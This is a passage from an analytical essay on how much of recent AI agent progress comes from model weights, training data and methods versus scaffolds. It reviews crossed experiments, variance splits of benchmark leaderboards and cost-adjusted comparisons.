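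Loss has not tracked capability closely in 2026 either. METR sees no bend in the Epoch Capabilities Index, or in an index of its own, when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. In a research note of December 5, which Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use long outputs as well as how well they predict text. Benchmarks that let a model write at length reward both abilities. OpenAI may have improved its models' use of long outputs for several years and then their text prediction, so overall capability grew fairly steadily while the loss first stood still and then fell.

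If that is right, the acceleration in loss is partly a shift from one kind of model progress to another, and we can infer little from it about how fast total model progress is growing. It would also be impossible to find the ecosystem's share by subtraction, because that requires a stable rate for converting loss into tasks completed. A single company's record already shows large gains in capability with almost no change in loss.

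Loss on code may also fall for reasons largely unrelated to general ability. Raschka lists the share of code in the training text among the choices developers still have to work out. Adding more code would presumably help a model predict OpenAI's codebase without making it better at biology. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example of the opposite error, in which a model that could never output the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover find it less obvious how to treat a company that trains its models to predict several tokens at once or changes its tokenizer.

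### Compute, data and methods

A company can lower a model's loss with more compute, better data or better training methods, and the loss alone doesn't show which of these it used. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts data and methods together as software progress.

Patel and Han (2026) ran a crossed experiment to separate those two in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on pairings of recipes and text from different years, using up to 10^19 FLOP of compute. The oldest pairing was essentially GPT-2's design with web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest recipe came from OLMo 2, an openly published model, and the newest text came from scrapes of the whole web that other models had filtered for usefulness.

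Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks and converted the results into compute savings. They did not use loss to compare the models, because training on each collection of text would lower loss more on some test texts than on others.

| Source of improvement, 2019 to 2025 | Gain in compute efficiency | Share of total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0 times | 66% |
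| Better training methods | 3.7 times | 34% |
| Both, if they multiply | 44 times | 100% |

A factor of 44 over six years is a factor of about 1.9 a year. The sum of separate effects for data and methods explained 88% of the variance in benchmark scores, so the two interacted little. The order in which they are counted therefore matters much less than it did for SAT solvers and computers.

These were tiny models, and Patel and Han doubt that the split holds for large ones. A small model has limited capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can still improve by training on a great deal of mediocre text. They also think their measure undervalues better methods, because many of the important ones kept very large training runs from failing, and an experiment with small runs doesn't measure that benefit.

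The same problem arises when dividing credit between methods and compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, invents a design that saves a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. Suppose a company adopts the design and also moves from the small run to the large one. Better methods get credit for a factor of 1.1 if the company counts the design first, and a factor of 4 if it counts the design last. The growth in compute gets credit for the rest. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, so compute would grow little between measurements and the ambiguity would stay small. The ambiguity can be large in a comparison across five or ten years.

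Mertens and co-authors at MIT studied 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025 to compare the effect of training compute with that of everything else. They related each model's benchmark results to its training compute, release date and developer, and used Shapley averaging to estimate how much each factor contributed to differences in performance. Among frontier models, greater training compute explained 80% to 90% of the differences. Below the frontier, techniques mattered much more because they reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of performance.

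The two studies are compatible because Patel and Han compared models with equal compute, so they could not measure what extra compute contributes. Frontier companies spend far more each year, and that spending outweighs the savings from better techniques. A smaller developer who wants last year's capability at a lower price depends mainly on those savings. The MIT figure describes differences between models, which may not match shares of growth over time.

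None of these shares includes the ecosystem, so even if compute explains 85% of the differences between frontier models, we can't tell from that whether new weights or new scaffolds helped users more.

### What made the weights improve

Even a perfect measurement of the model effect would not show what caused it. People use tools to train new weights, and coding agents now do part of that work. If a better scaffold lets researchers run twice as many experiments and the next model is better as a result, the gain appears in the weights, so it counts as model progress under the rule used here. Without the scaffold, though, that gain would have come later or not at all.

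Data work seems especially open to help from AI agents. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that an automated researcher could have found many past improvements in training text by training small models on different data and comparing the results. If better data produced most of the software progress, agents that can run such experiments could speed up that progress considerably.

Timing offers some evidence on whether this has already happened. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that the capability scores of OpenAI's leading models began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's speedup to coding agents, but nobody explained OpenAI's that way, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. nostalgebraist suspects that each company sped up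 once, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic did so later.

That is a plausible reading of sparse data, and it weakens the case that tools caused the recent acceleration in capability scores. Tools could still have made a smaller contribution, and this reading doesn't cover pretraining, where OpenAI's acceleration came in 2026, when agents were much better. A company could test the effect of tools directly by giving some of its research teams older ones for a few months and comparing their results with those of other teams.

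The distinction matters in any scenario where one part of the system stops improving. If scaffolds stopped improving while training continued, a forecaster who extrapolated the recent pace of model progress could overestimate future models, because some of that pace may depend on research tools continuing to improve. A cap on pretraining loss, such as Pachocki proposes, would still allow substantial progress through later training. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

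## Experiments that run the same models in different scaffolds

Researchers can measure how much scaffolds add by running every model in every scaffold on the same tasks. They can't get this from measurements of the weights. Several teams published crossed experiments of this kind in 2026. Some found that the scaffold hardly matters, and others found that it matters more than the model. The results differ mostly because the teams compared different models and scaffolds.

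### Dividing the variance

For *MedicalHarness*, researchers at Northwestern University ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each, or 8,025 runs in all. The scaffolds were Claude Code, Codex and three general-purpose agents called OpenClaw, Hermes and ZeroClaw. For each type of task, the researchers wrote the average score of model *m* in scaffold *h* on repetition *r* as

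*y_mhr* = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + ε_mhr.

Here μ is the average of all the scores. The model effect α_m is the model's own average, over all scaffolds, minus μ. The scaffold effect β_h is the scaffold's average, over all models, minus μ. The interaction γ_mh is what remains of a pair's average score after subtracting μ, α_m and β_h, and ε_mhr is the noise, the difference between one repetition and the pair's average. With *M* models, *H* scaffolds and *R* repetitions, the total variation splits into four sums:

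total = *HR* Σα_m² + *MR* Σβ_h² + *R* Σγ_mh² + Σε_mhr².

Dividing each sum of squares by the total gives its share of the variance. The split is exact because every model ran in every scaffold the same number of times. Each model-scaffold pair needs more than one run to distinguish interaction from noise.

Shares of variance are calculated from squared effects, which exaggerates the gap between a larger cause and a smaller one. In the invented two-by-two table used earlier, with scores of 20%, 30%, 50% and 75%, the new model adds 37.5 points on average and the new scaffold adds 17.5, a ratio of about two to one. Their shares of the variance are 80% and 17%, a ratio of nearly five to one, and the remaining 3% is interaction. A scaffold with a small share of the variance may therefore still raise scores substantially.

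| Type of medical task | Model | Scaffold | Interaction | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculations | 73% | 5% | 10% | 12% |
| Finding facts in long patient histories | 47% | 25% | 14% | 13% |
| Processing clinical data | 36% | 10% | 14% | 40% |
| Using hospital websites | 73% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| Average | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |

The model mattered more than the scaffold on every type of task. The data processing results were noisy because success was rare, and even the best pair of model and scaffold completed only about 10% of the tasks.

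Much of the scaffold effect came from whether the agent submitted an answer. The researchers compared the scaffolds for each of the five models on calculation tasks and on retrieval tasks. In eight of these ten comparisons, scores on the questions that all five scaffolds answered differed by only 2 to 6 points, whereas the share of questions answered differed by as much as 54 points. One model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reached the one-hour time limit in 50 of its 96 calculation runs in ZeroClaw. A better scaffold would have helped this model mostly by getting it to finish more runs, rather than by making its calculations more accurate.

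### Similar models make scaffolds look important

The same experiment gives a ratio for comparing the two causes directly. It divides the average variance from changing only the scaffold by the average variance from changing only the model. In terms of the shares above,

ratio = (scaffold + interaction) / (model + interaction).

For retrieval from patient histories, the ratio rose from 0.64 to 1.45 when the researchers left out two of the five models, although the tasks and scaffolds were the same. For calculations, it rose from 0.18 to 0.82. *MedicalHarness* also cites a ratio of 7.8 from *Stop comparing LLM agents without disclosing the harness* (2026), which tested three leading models in three configurations of one scaffold on some SWE-bench tasks.

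In *FromPitch2Board*, Zang (2026) had agents manage a football club for a simulated season, which meant picking the team, trading players and keeping to a budget. The score is how many standard deviations an agent's league points are above or below those of a simple rule-based manager. Zang ran two DeepSeek models, Flash and Pro, in four scaffolds: a stateless one, in which the model remembered nothing between decisions, and the coding agents Pi, Claude Code and Codex.

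| Scaffold | DeepSeek Flash | DeepSeek Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Pi | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| Claude Code | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| Codex | 1.15 | 1.14 |

The formula above, applied to these eight averages, attributes 96% of the variance to the scaffold and less than 1% to the model. The rest is interaction and noise. The two models were about equally good at the job, so the model effects are close to zero and the scaffold accounts for nearly all the variance. Any experiment with two similar models will produce this result unless the scaffolds are also nearly identical.

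Zang also tried GPT-5.6, but only in the stateless scaffold, where it scored 0.08. It had become passive, skipping 58% of its decisions when it was responsible for the whole club, compared with 1% when it could buy players but not sell them. Suppose the experiment had paired Flash with GPT-5.6 instead of Pro, and the other scaffolds had helped GPT-5.6 exactly as much as they helped Flash. The model's share would then be 72% and the scaffold's 28%, with the same four scaffolds and the same gains from using them. (The real figures could be quite different, since a scaffold that prompted GPT-5.6 to act might have cured the passivity.)

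Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, compared three models of very different ability in two similar scaffolds. The models were a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Both scaffolds ran a simple loop of reasoning and tool use, and differed mainly in how the model formatted its tool requests. Across more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific fields, from molecular simulation to identifying unknown metal ions in solution, the researchers attributed 41.4% of the explained variance to the base model and 1.5% to the scaffold.

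Those percentages aren't directly comparable with the ones for medical tasks. The 41.4% is the share for each model's estimated reasoning ability, which the researchers obtained from separate test questions in each field. Another 30.1% comes from differences between tasks, which *MedicalHarness* removes by analysing each type of task on its own. A share of 1.5% is believable for a change of format, but it can't support the paper's broader conclusion that scaffold engineering alone won't fix AI agents' poor reasoning.

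Another experiment by Ríos-García and colleagues supports that conclusion better. They started agents partway through an earlier successful run, which is more help than most scaffolds give. In routine workflows, one or two steps from the earlier run were enough to raise the success rate. In tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. The experiment still did not test a scaffold that checks an agent's reasoning and makes it try again.

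### Weak baselines and capable ones

The size of the scaffold effect also depends on the worst scaffold in the comparison. In the football simulation, the averages of the best and worst scaffolds differ by 0.43, but excluding the stateless scaffold reduces the difference to 0.16.

CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data, has the most dramatic case. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* reports these scores on a corrected version with 39 tasks:

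| Scaffold | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 51% | 82% | 100% |
| OpenCode | 85% | 82% | 82% |
| The model maker's own (Codex or Claude Code) | 95% | 90% | 92% |

Moving GPT-5.4 from CORE-Agent to Codex raised its score by 44 points. Within Codex, GPT-5.4 scored only 10 points higher than GPT-5, partly because scores were already near the maximum. Yet CORE-Agent was the best scaffold for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 by 18 points in CORE-Agent, but the two tied in OpenCode.

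The same model worked differently in different scaffolds. GPT-5.4 read values off images of figures in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs but in only 1% of its Codex runs, where it usually relied on the code's text output. Reading figures worked well after the original code had run cleanly, but agents that resorted to it after abandoning the code were right only about half the time.

The paper concludes that model and scaffold effects are "not cleanly separable", so forecasters can't use a single number for the effect of a scaffold or a new model. But the conclusion also reflects the experiment's design. Each model-scaffold pair was run only once, so interaction can't be separated from noise, and the reasoning settings varied. In OpenCode, for instance, Opus 4.5 used extended reasoning and Opus 4.6 did not. The 44-point gap is far too large to be chance, but some of the smaller differences may be.

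According to the paper's calculations, both GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5 would have scored 100% if someone had picked the best scaffold for each task. This is weaker evidence that the scaffolds complement each other than it may seem, because picking the best of three runs after seeing the results would raise the score even if all three scaffolds were identical.

Differences between scaffolds are much smaller when the baseline is simple but capable. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 284 tasks: answering questions about code, writing tests and restructuring programs. It ran four models both in their makers' scaffolds and in mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a command line.

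| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Maker's scaffold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.0% | 43.5% | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38.9% | 41.9% | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.8% | 34.9% | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.7% | 25.2% | 1.5 |

The margin of error on each score is about three points, so only GPT-5.4's gain is clear on its own, although all four changes are in the same direction. The eight models that Raghavendra and colleagues tested in the minimal scaffold scored between 15% and 39%, a much larger difference than any change of scaffold made.

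The two Opus rows form a complete two-by-two table with almost no interaction between model and scaffold. The newer model adds 7.1 points in mini-SWE-agent and 7.0 in Claude Code, so it hardly matters whether the model change or the scaffold change is counted first. The scaffold's effect varies by task, however, which the averages hide. Opus 4.7 did 10 points better at restructuring in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent, but 5 points worse at writing tests. Because mini-SWE-agent is a simple scaffold rather than an old one, the 3-point gain from using Claude Code shows what an elaborate scaffold adds to a plain one today, not how much scaffolds have improved over the years.

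METR's comparison of time horizons fits this pattern. Neither Claude Code with Opus 4.5 nor Codex with GPT-5 had a significant advantage over METR's own scaffolds. Those scaffolds are a strong baseline because METR picks one for each model in preliminary trials.

The commercial scaffolds may still help by an amount too small for METR to detect reliably. They would lengthen time horizons by 8% to 26% if the gains in the table carried over to METR's tasks, all the tasks took people equally long, and β in METR's curve were 1. METR could easily miss a difference of that size, even with 228 tasks. At the recent pace of one doubling every 131 days, the difference equals about two to six weeks of progress, so the trend in time horizons would probably look much the same if METR had used commercial products, at least for models of that period.

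### Whether stronger models need scaffolds less

If scaffolds mostly make up for weaknesses in the model, their contribution should shrink as models improve. Starace registered this prediction before testing it with three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, with three attempts at each question. The first scaffold used ReAct, a plain loop of reasoning and action. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater who reviewed the answer. The third had the model write a complete plan and then carry it out. The table shows the gap in percentage points between the best and worst scaffold for each model, excluding runs ended by a particular software fault.

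| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions | Harder questions, without ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The stronger models had smaller gaps on the easier questions. But on the harder ones, Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, had the largest gap, so Starace rejected the prediction.

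The 28-point gap depends on how crashed runs are counted, though. Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that the client software didn't recognise, which ended about a fifth of Opus's runs on the harder questions in the two planning scaffolds and none in ReAct. The gap is 28 points if those runs are left out and 14 if they count as failures. The true gap is probably between the two, because counting crashes as failures understates how well the planning scaffolds perform, while leaving them out overstates it if crashes were more common on difficult questions.

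The ReAct scaffold also had a web browser instead of web search and lacked a text editor, so comparisons with it test the tools as well as the way of working. The last column compares only the two planning scaffolds, which had identical tools. In that comparison, Opus's gap nearly disappears but Haiku's remains, so Haiku, the weakest model, is by far the most sensitive to the scaffold, much as Starace had predicted.

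That was not the planned test, and two scaffolds give less room for differences than three. Opus's larger gap is still a scaffold effect, since tools are also part of the ecosystem, but it is weak evidence that strong models benefit more from separate planning and review. Starace also turned off every model's reasoning mode, and models that reason before acting may need a planning stage even less.

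In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models of different generations in mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode, a much more elaborate scaffold. On SWE-bench Pro, where agents repair reported faults in existing software, OpenCode's advantage shrank from 6.0 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with the newer Qwen3.7-Max. The DeepSeek results were less regular. OpenCode made little difference for the early DeepSeek-R1, helped the middle generations more, and added only 0.6 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

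The pattern reversed on ProgramBench, where agents must write a whole program that behaves like an existing one. Only the newest models reliably did better in OpenCode, by 8.8 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One explanation for both results is that an elaborate scaffold helps when a task is too hard for the model alone but the model is good enough to use the scaffold's features. Hu and colleagues add that developers may have trained recent models specifically on repair tasks, which would make them less dependent on a scaffold for those tasks.

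If that explanation is right, a forecaster who watches one benchmark will see the scaffold's contribution shrink, even as scaffolds contribute more on harder tasks. Their total contribution could then stay fairly constant for years, although almost every individual gain is temporary.

### Which parts of a scaffold help

Whole scaffolds differ in dozens of ways, so Hu and colleagues also started from mini-SWE-agent and added one part at a time. They tested each version on all 200 ProgramBench tasks.

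| Part added | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Helper agents designed for this kind of task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| A to-do list | Small gain | Small gain |
| Instructions that the model loads when needed | Small gain | Larger gain |
| General-purpose helper agents | Loss | Loss |
| Condensing long histories | −4.9 | −3.9 |
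| All of these together | +7.4 | +6.2 |

The gains from individual parts overlap. For Qwen3.7-Max, the separate effects of the two best parts sum to 10.5 points, but the full set, which includes the two harmful parts, adds only 7.4. That is still about four fifths of Claude Code's advantage over mini-SWE-agent on the same tasks. A few well-chosen parts can evidently provide most of the benefit of a commercial scaffold, which makes such gains easy to copy.

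The best helper agents had three jobs: studying how the original program behaves, comparing its output with the new version's, and reviewing the submission. On a task to recreate jq, a data-processing tool, Qwen3.7-Max in mini-SWE-agent ran the original program 133 times, and its own version passed 25% of the tests. With all the extra parts added, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. On a calendar program, mini-SWE-agent had made too few trial runs rather than too many, and the extra parts raised the number from 3 to 45 and the pass rate from 62% to 75%. These helpers are so closely suited to ProgramBench that their gains may not carry over to other work.

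Condensing the history hurt on ProgramBench, but it was vital in some of the medical tasks. *MedicalHarness* tested a scaffold whose parts could be switched off one at a time, and limited the model's input to about 65,000 tokens. Without summaries, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B ran out of room in 67 of 72 attempts at the website tasks, and its success rate fell from 44% to 5%. The five ready-made scaffolds gave the models their full input limits and summarised in only 2% to 5% of runs. On ProgramBench, condensing cut the text sent to the models by more than half, and probably removed requirements they needed later. Summaries seem to be worth the lost detail mainly when the model would otherwise run out of room, so this part of the scaffold should matter less as models accept longer inputs.

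The effects of other parts of the scaffold depended on the model. Without an explicit plan, GPT-OSS-120B gave up early on the website tasks and its success rate fell from 18% to about zero, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did as well as before. An experiment with only one model would have missed this difference. In the calculation tasks, a feature meant to save tokens made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B use three times as many for the same score. The feature hid the tools behind a search function and required the model to call any tool it found through a special command, but Qwen3.6-35B-A3B kept calling tools by name, which the scaffold rejected.

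### Unequal budgets and familiar scaffolds

A scaffold can also raise scores by making the model do more work. In *SWE Atlas*, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 made 1.5 to 2 times as many tool calls in their makers' scaffolds as in mini-SWE-agent, so some of the 3-to-5-point difference may come from extra computation. *MedicalHarness* gave every run an hour, but token use typically differed by a factor of 2.6 between scaffolds running the same model.

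More tool calls do not always lead to better results. On the harder GAIA questions, models made an average of 22 tool calls in ReAct, compared with 9 and 6 in the planning scaffolds, yet ReAct had the lowest score for four of the five models. Setting equal token limits would not be enough to compare scaffolds, because some are partly designed to keep a model working longer. Reporting scores at several budgets would be more informative, because it would show whether a scaffold uses computation better or just uses more of it.

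Training is harder to control for. If a model does badly in one scaffold only because its maker trained it in another, the difference will show up in a crossed experiment as a scaffold effect or an interaction. GPT-5.4's sharp drop in CORE-Agent looks like an example. But Opus 4.6 did better in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code, which its maker designed for it.

The medical experiment also contains a counterexample. Only 2 of its 20 combinations of model and task type had a clearly best scaffold. Both involved OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which did best in Claude Code. On the website tasks, that model succeeded 26% of the time in Claude Code and never in OpenAI's Codex.

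None of these experiments could control which scaffolds the models had been trained with, so we don't know how much, if at all, models do better in familiar scaffolds. A direct test would run OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models in both Codex and Claude Code, with identical tools and several token limits. If each model did clearly better in its own developer's scaffold, part of what now looks like scaffold progress would be the result of training, and that part would disappear when users switched to a different scaffold.

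## Statistical splits of public agent leaderboards

Crossed experiments are expensive, so most include only a handful of models. Public leaderboards already hold more than a hundred runs each, where a run is one model in one scaffold attempting every task. These runs are free to analyse, but nobody planned them as experiments. Developers choose models and scaffolds that suit each other and rarely submit other combinations.

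### Ability as a sum of three parts

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified and 143 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The method, item response theory, is closely related to the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but here the abilities belong to runs and the difficulties to single tasks. If *P* is the probability that a run solves a task,

logit(*P*) = μ + γ + δ − *b*,

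where *b* is the difficulty of the task and the other three terms make up the run's ability. The model contributes μ, the scaffold contributes γ, and δ is whatever remains for that particular pair. This remainder includes the interaction between model and scaffold, but also luck and anything the leaderboard's labels leave out, such as the number of attempts.

Bulut assumed that each kind of effect follows a normal distribution and estimated its variance. Across all SWE-bench Verified runs, the estimates were 1.66 for models, 1.19 for scaffolds and 0.29 for pairs. Dividing each by their sum gives the shares in the top row of the table. The "core" is the part of a leaderboard where every model ran in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold ran at least two models.

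| Data | Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, one disclosed model | 109 | 68% | 24% | 7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, core | 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, core | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, even scaffolds' 8% share of the variance on Terminal-Bench 2.0 represents a useful gain. On a task that an average run has an even chance of solving, a scaffold one standard deviation better than average raises that chance to about 62%, and a model one standard deviation better raises it to about 82%.

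These shares also leave out the differences between tasks, which other studies count. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks. The task accounted for 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model for 2.7%, the scaffold for 0.3% and the interaction between model and scaffold for 0.4%. Most of the rest was variation between individual attempts. If we count only the variance from the model, the scaffold and their interaction, the shares are 80%, 9% and 11%, which is close to Bulut's result for the SWE-bench core.

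### Why the 38% is unreliable

Of the 111 models in Bulut's SWE-bench data, 93 appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds ran only one model. Suppose a company submits its own model in its own scaffold, neither appears anywhere else, and the run is one logit better than average. The data can't show how to divide that logit, so the statistical procedure divides it in proportion to the estimated variances, giving 0.53 to the model, 0.38 to the scaffold and 0.09 to the pair. The analysis is meant to discover those shares, so a run like this can't help to establish them.

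The core avoids this problem, but it has only ten models and ten scaffolds. Bulut's 95% intervals run from 54% to 93% for the model's share and from 2% to 39% for the scaffold's. The original 38% estimate for scaffolds is just inside that range. Dropping the scaffold term did not significantly worsen the fit in the core.

The core's runs also vary much more in ability than the full leaderboard's, with a total variance of about 6.3 compared with 3.1. The estimated model variance tripled, while the scaffold variance fell only from 1.19 to 0.85. If the core's scaffold and pair variances applied to a leaderboard with the original total, the model's share would be about 63%, the scaffold's 27% and the pair's 10%. Part of the rise in the model's share from 53% to 81% therefore comes from comparing more unequal models, which also raised the model's share in the crossed experiments.

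Terminal-Bench 2.0 is better evidence. More than half of its models appear in several scaffolds, every submission goes through the same testing software, and most runs made five attempts at each task. The intervals for the shares are therefore narrow, at 82% to 93% for the model and 4% to 14% for the scaffold. These shares describe submissions from October 2025 to May 2026 and would differ with another mix of models.

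Scaffold estimates seem fragile in general. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* repeated its variance split after removing one combination of benchmark and scaffold at a time, and the scaffold effect was among the terms that changed the most. Simple data errors can also greatly distort the results. Bulut found two SWE-bench runs whose detailed results contradicted their reported scores. One had a reported score of 69.6% but listed every task as unsolved. Including both runs would have raised the pair variance from 0.29 to 1.67, which an analyst could have mistaken for a strong interaction.

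### Whether model and scaffold effects add

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) earlier used a simpler formula in *Agent Psychometrics*, which has no pair term and adds the model's ability to the scaffold's to get a run's ability. This let them combine four coding benchmarks that had few runs in common. To test the formula, they predicted the results of runs whose model and scaffold both appeared elsewhere but never together. They measured accuracy as the chance that a solved task had a higher predicted probability of being solved than an unsolved one. The formula scored 0.93 on SWE-bench Verified, against 0.85 for a prediction based only on how often other agents solved each task.

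That is a good result, but it is weaker evidence for addition than it looks. When Ge and colleagues compared formulas on SWE-bench Verified, adding the two abilities scored 0.939, while using only the larger or only the smaller scored 0.937. These formulas represent very different assumptions about how a scaffold helps a model, but they score almost the same because most of the accuracy comes from knowing which tasks are hard.

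*Coding Agents Have Converged* tested directly for interactions between scaffold and model in nine comparisons, each of two scaffolds across two models. Six interactions were statistically significant, and in some comparisons the better scaffold depended on the model. EPAM's agent solved about 9 more tasks than Agentless, a fixed repair procedure, when both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but about 66 fewer when both used GPT-4o.

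This reversal may have more to do with scaffold versions than with the models. EPAM's figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the average of its three submissions, the first of which solved 198 tasks, compared with 254 for Agentless. If EPAM had stopped after its first submission, Agentless would have been ahead with both models, and the interaction would have been about 10 tasks instead of about 75.

The same paper fitted a purely additive formula that explained 98.9% of the variance in the scores. But the formula has 16 adjustable numbers and was fitted to only 20 combinations of model and scaffold, so a close fit was to be expected.

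Bulut's pair term could reconcile the two results. On both leaderboards, dropping it makes the fit clearly worse, so model and scaffold abilities don't simply add. The term is small, though, and ignoring it usually does little harm. Bulut predicted each Terminal-Bench run's score from the other runs. When the run's model and scaffold both appeared in other runs, the prediction was off by 4.1 points on average, compared with 4.9 points when using only the average score of the same model's other runs. On SWE-bench Verified, knowing the scaffold did not improve predictions.

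The ranking of two scaffolds reverses more easily than the ranking of two models, because scaffolds differ less. When Bulut compared pairs of models that had run in the same two scaffolds, which model did better depended on the scaffold in only 2 of 15 cases, and both were close. Close cases are common at the top of a leaderboard. In *SWE-Nexus* (2026), a test of 12 models in three scaffolds, Claude Opus 4.8 solved the most tasks in Claude Code and OpenCode, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 tied for first in Cline.

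Some reported reversals are probably noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a small test of three models in four scaffolds on customer-service tasks. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 27 points, but repeating one run with identical settings moved the score by 13 points, a difference of two tasks out of 15.

### When price counts

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Just a Wrapper?*, reached almost the opposite conclusion to Bulut's. They used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which reports the accuracy and cost of 18 models on eight benchmarks. They predicted each run's accuracy, in logits, from its benchmark and the logarithm of its cost, which together explained about half of the variance. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding that of the model. In the most extreme cases, a specialised scaffold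 reached the same accuracy as a general one at about a hundredth of the cost. They equate this saving with roughly two years of progress, because the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling about tenfold a year.

Much of the disagreement comes from what the two analyses measure. Bulut asks which runs solve more tasks regardless of cost, while Gundlach and colleagues ask which solve more for their price. Accounting for price can reverse the answer even when the scores are identical. Suppose, for example, that accuracy across a leaderboard rises by 0.5 logits for every tenfold increase in cost.

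- One model costs ten times as much as another and scores 0.5 logits higher. Bulut's method credits the better model with the whole 0.5. After adjusting for price, the difference is zero.
- Two scaffolds achieve the same accuracy, one for $1 and the other for $100. Bulut's method finds no difference between them. After adjusting for price, the cheap scaffold is a full logit better.

Strong models tend to be expensive, so adjusting for price removes part of their advantage along with the cost of inefficient scaffolds. This adjustment makes sense for a customer choosing an agent on a budget, but less sense for estimating the contribution of improved weights to capability.

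Computation is still worth considering, since some scaffolds get better results by using far more of it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in the Meta-Harness scaffold and 62.9% in Terminus 2. The median attempt used 755,000 input tokens in Meta-Harness and 79,000 in Terminus 2. Bulut's method credits the scaffold with the extra 13.5 points without accounting for the extra tokens.

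The baseline in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard favours scaffolds. Most comparisons are between a scaffold made for one benchmark and the same general-purpose scaffold, which requires the model to write Python code for every action, even a web search. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on this choice. The statistical controls also favour scaffolds. Each model gets a single effect for all the benchmarks it attempted, so the estimate for a model that is good at programming and poor at browsing is a compromise between the two. Most scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so their effects can fit that benchmark closely.

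More typical reductions in token use are much smaller than a hundredfold. In the experiment by Dan and colleagues, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in a scaffold called Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three scaffolds. Accuracy hardly changed for either model, so the scaffold again affected token use more than success.

Cheaper runs affect takeoff by allowing more copies of an agent, as in GATE, rather than by adding new abilities. Bulut's shares are therefore more useful for estimating when AI will be able to do a given kind of work, while the results on price are more useful for estimating how much of that work it will do.

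### Whether better models narrow the spread

If scaffolds are contributing less, newer models' scores should vary less between scaffolds. Guo and colleagues collected public results that at first seem to show this. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. The table adds other models from the survey and, for SWE-bench Verified, excludes results from the model makers' own scaffolds.

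| Benchmark and model | Lowest and highest score | Spread in points | Spread in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SWE-bench Verified** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% and 38.8% | 15.6 | 0.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% and 53.6% | 20.0 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% and 72.4% | 7.5 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 73.2% and 77.6% | 4.4 | 0.24 |
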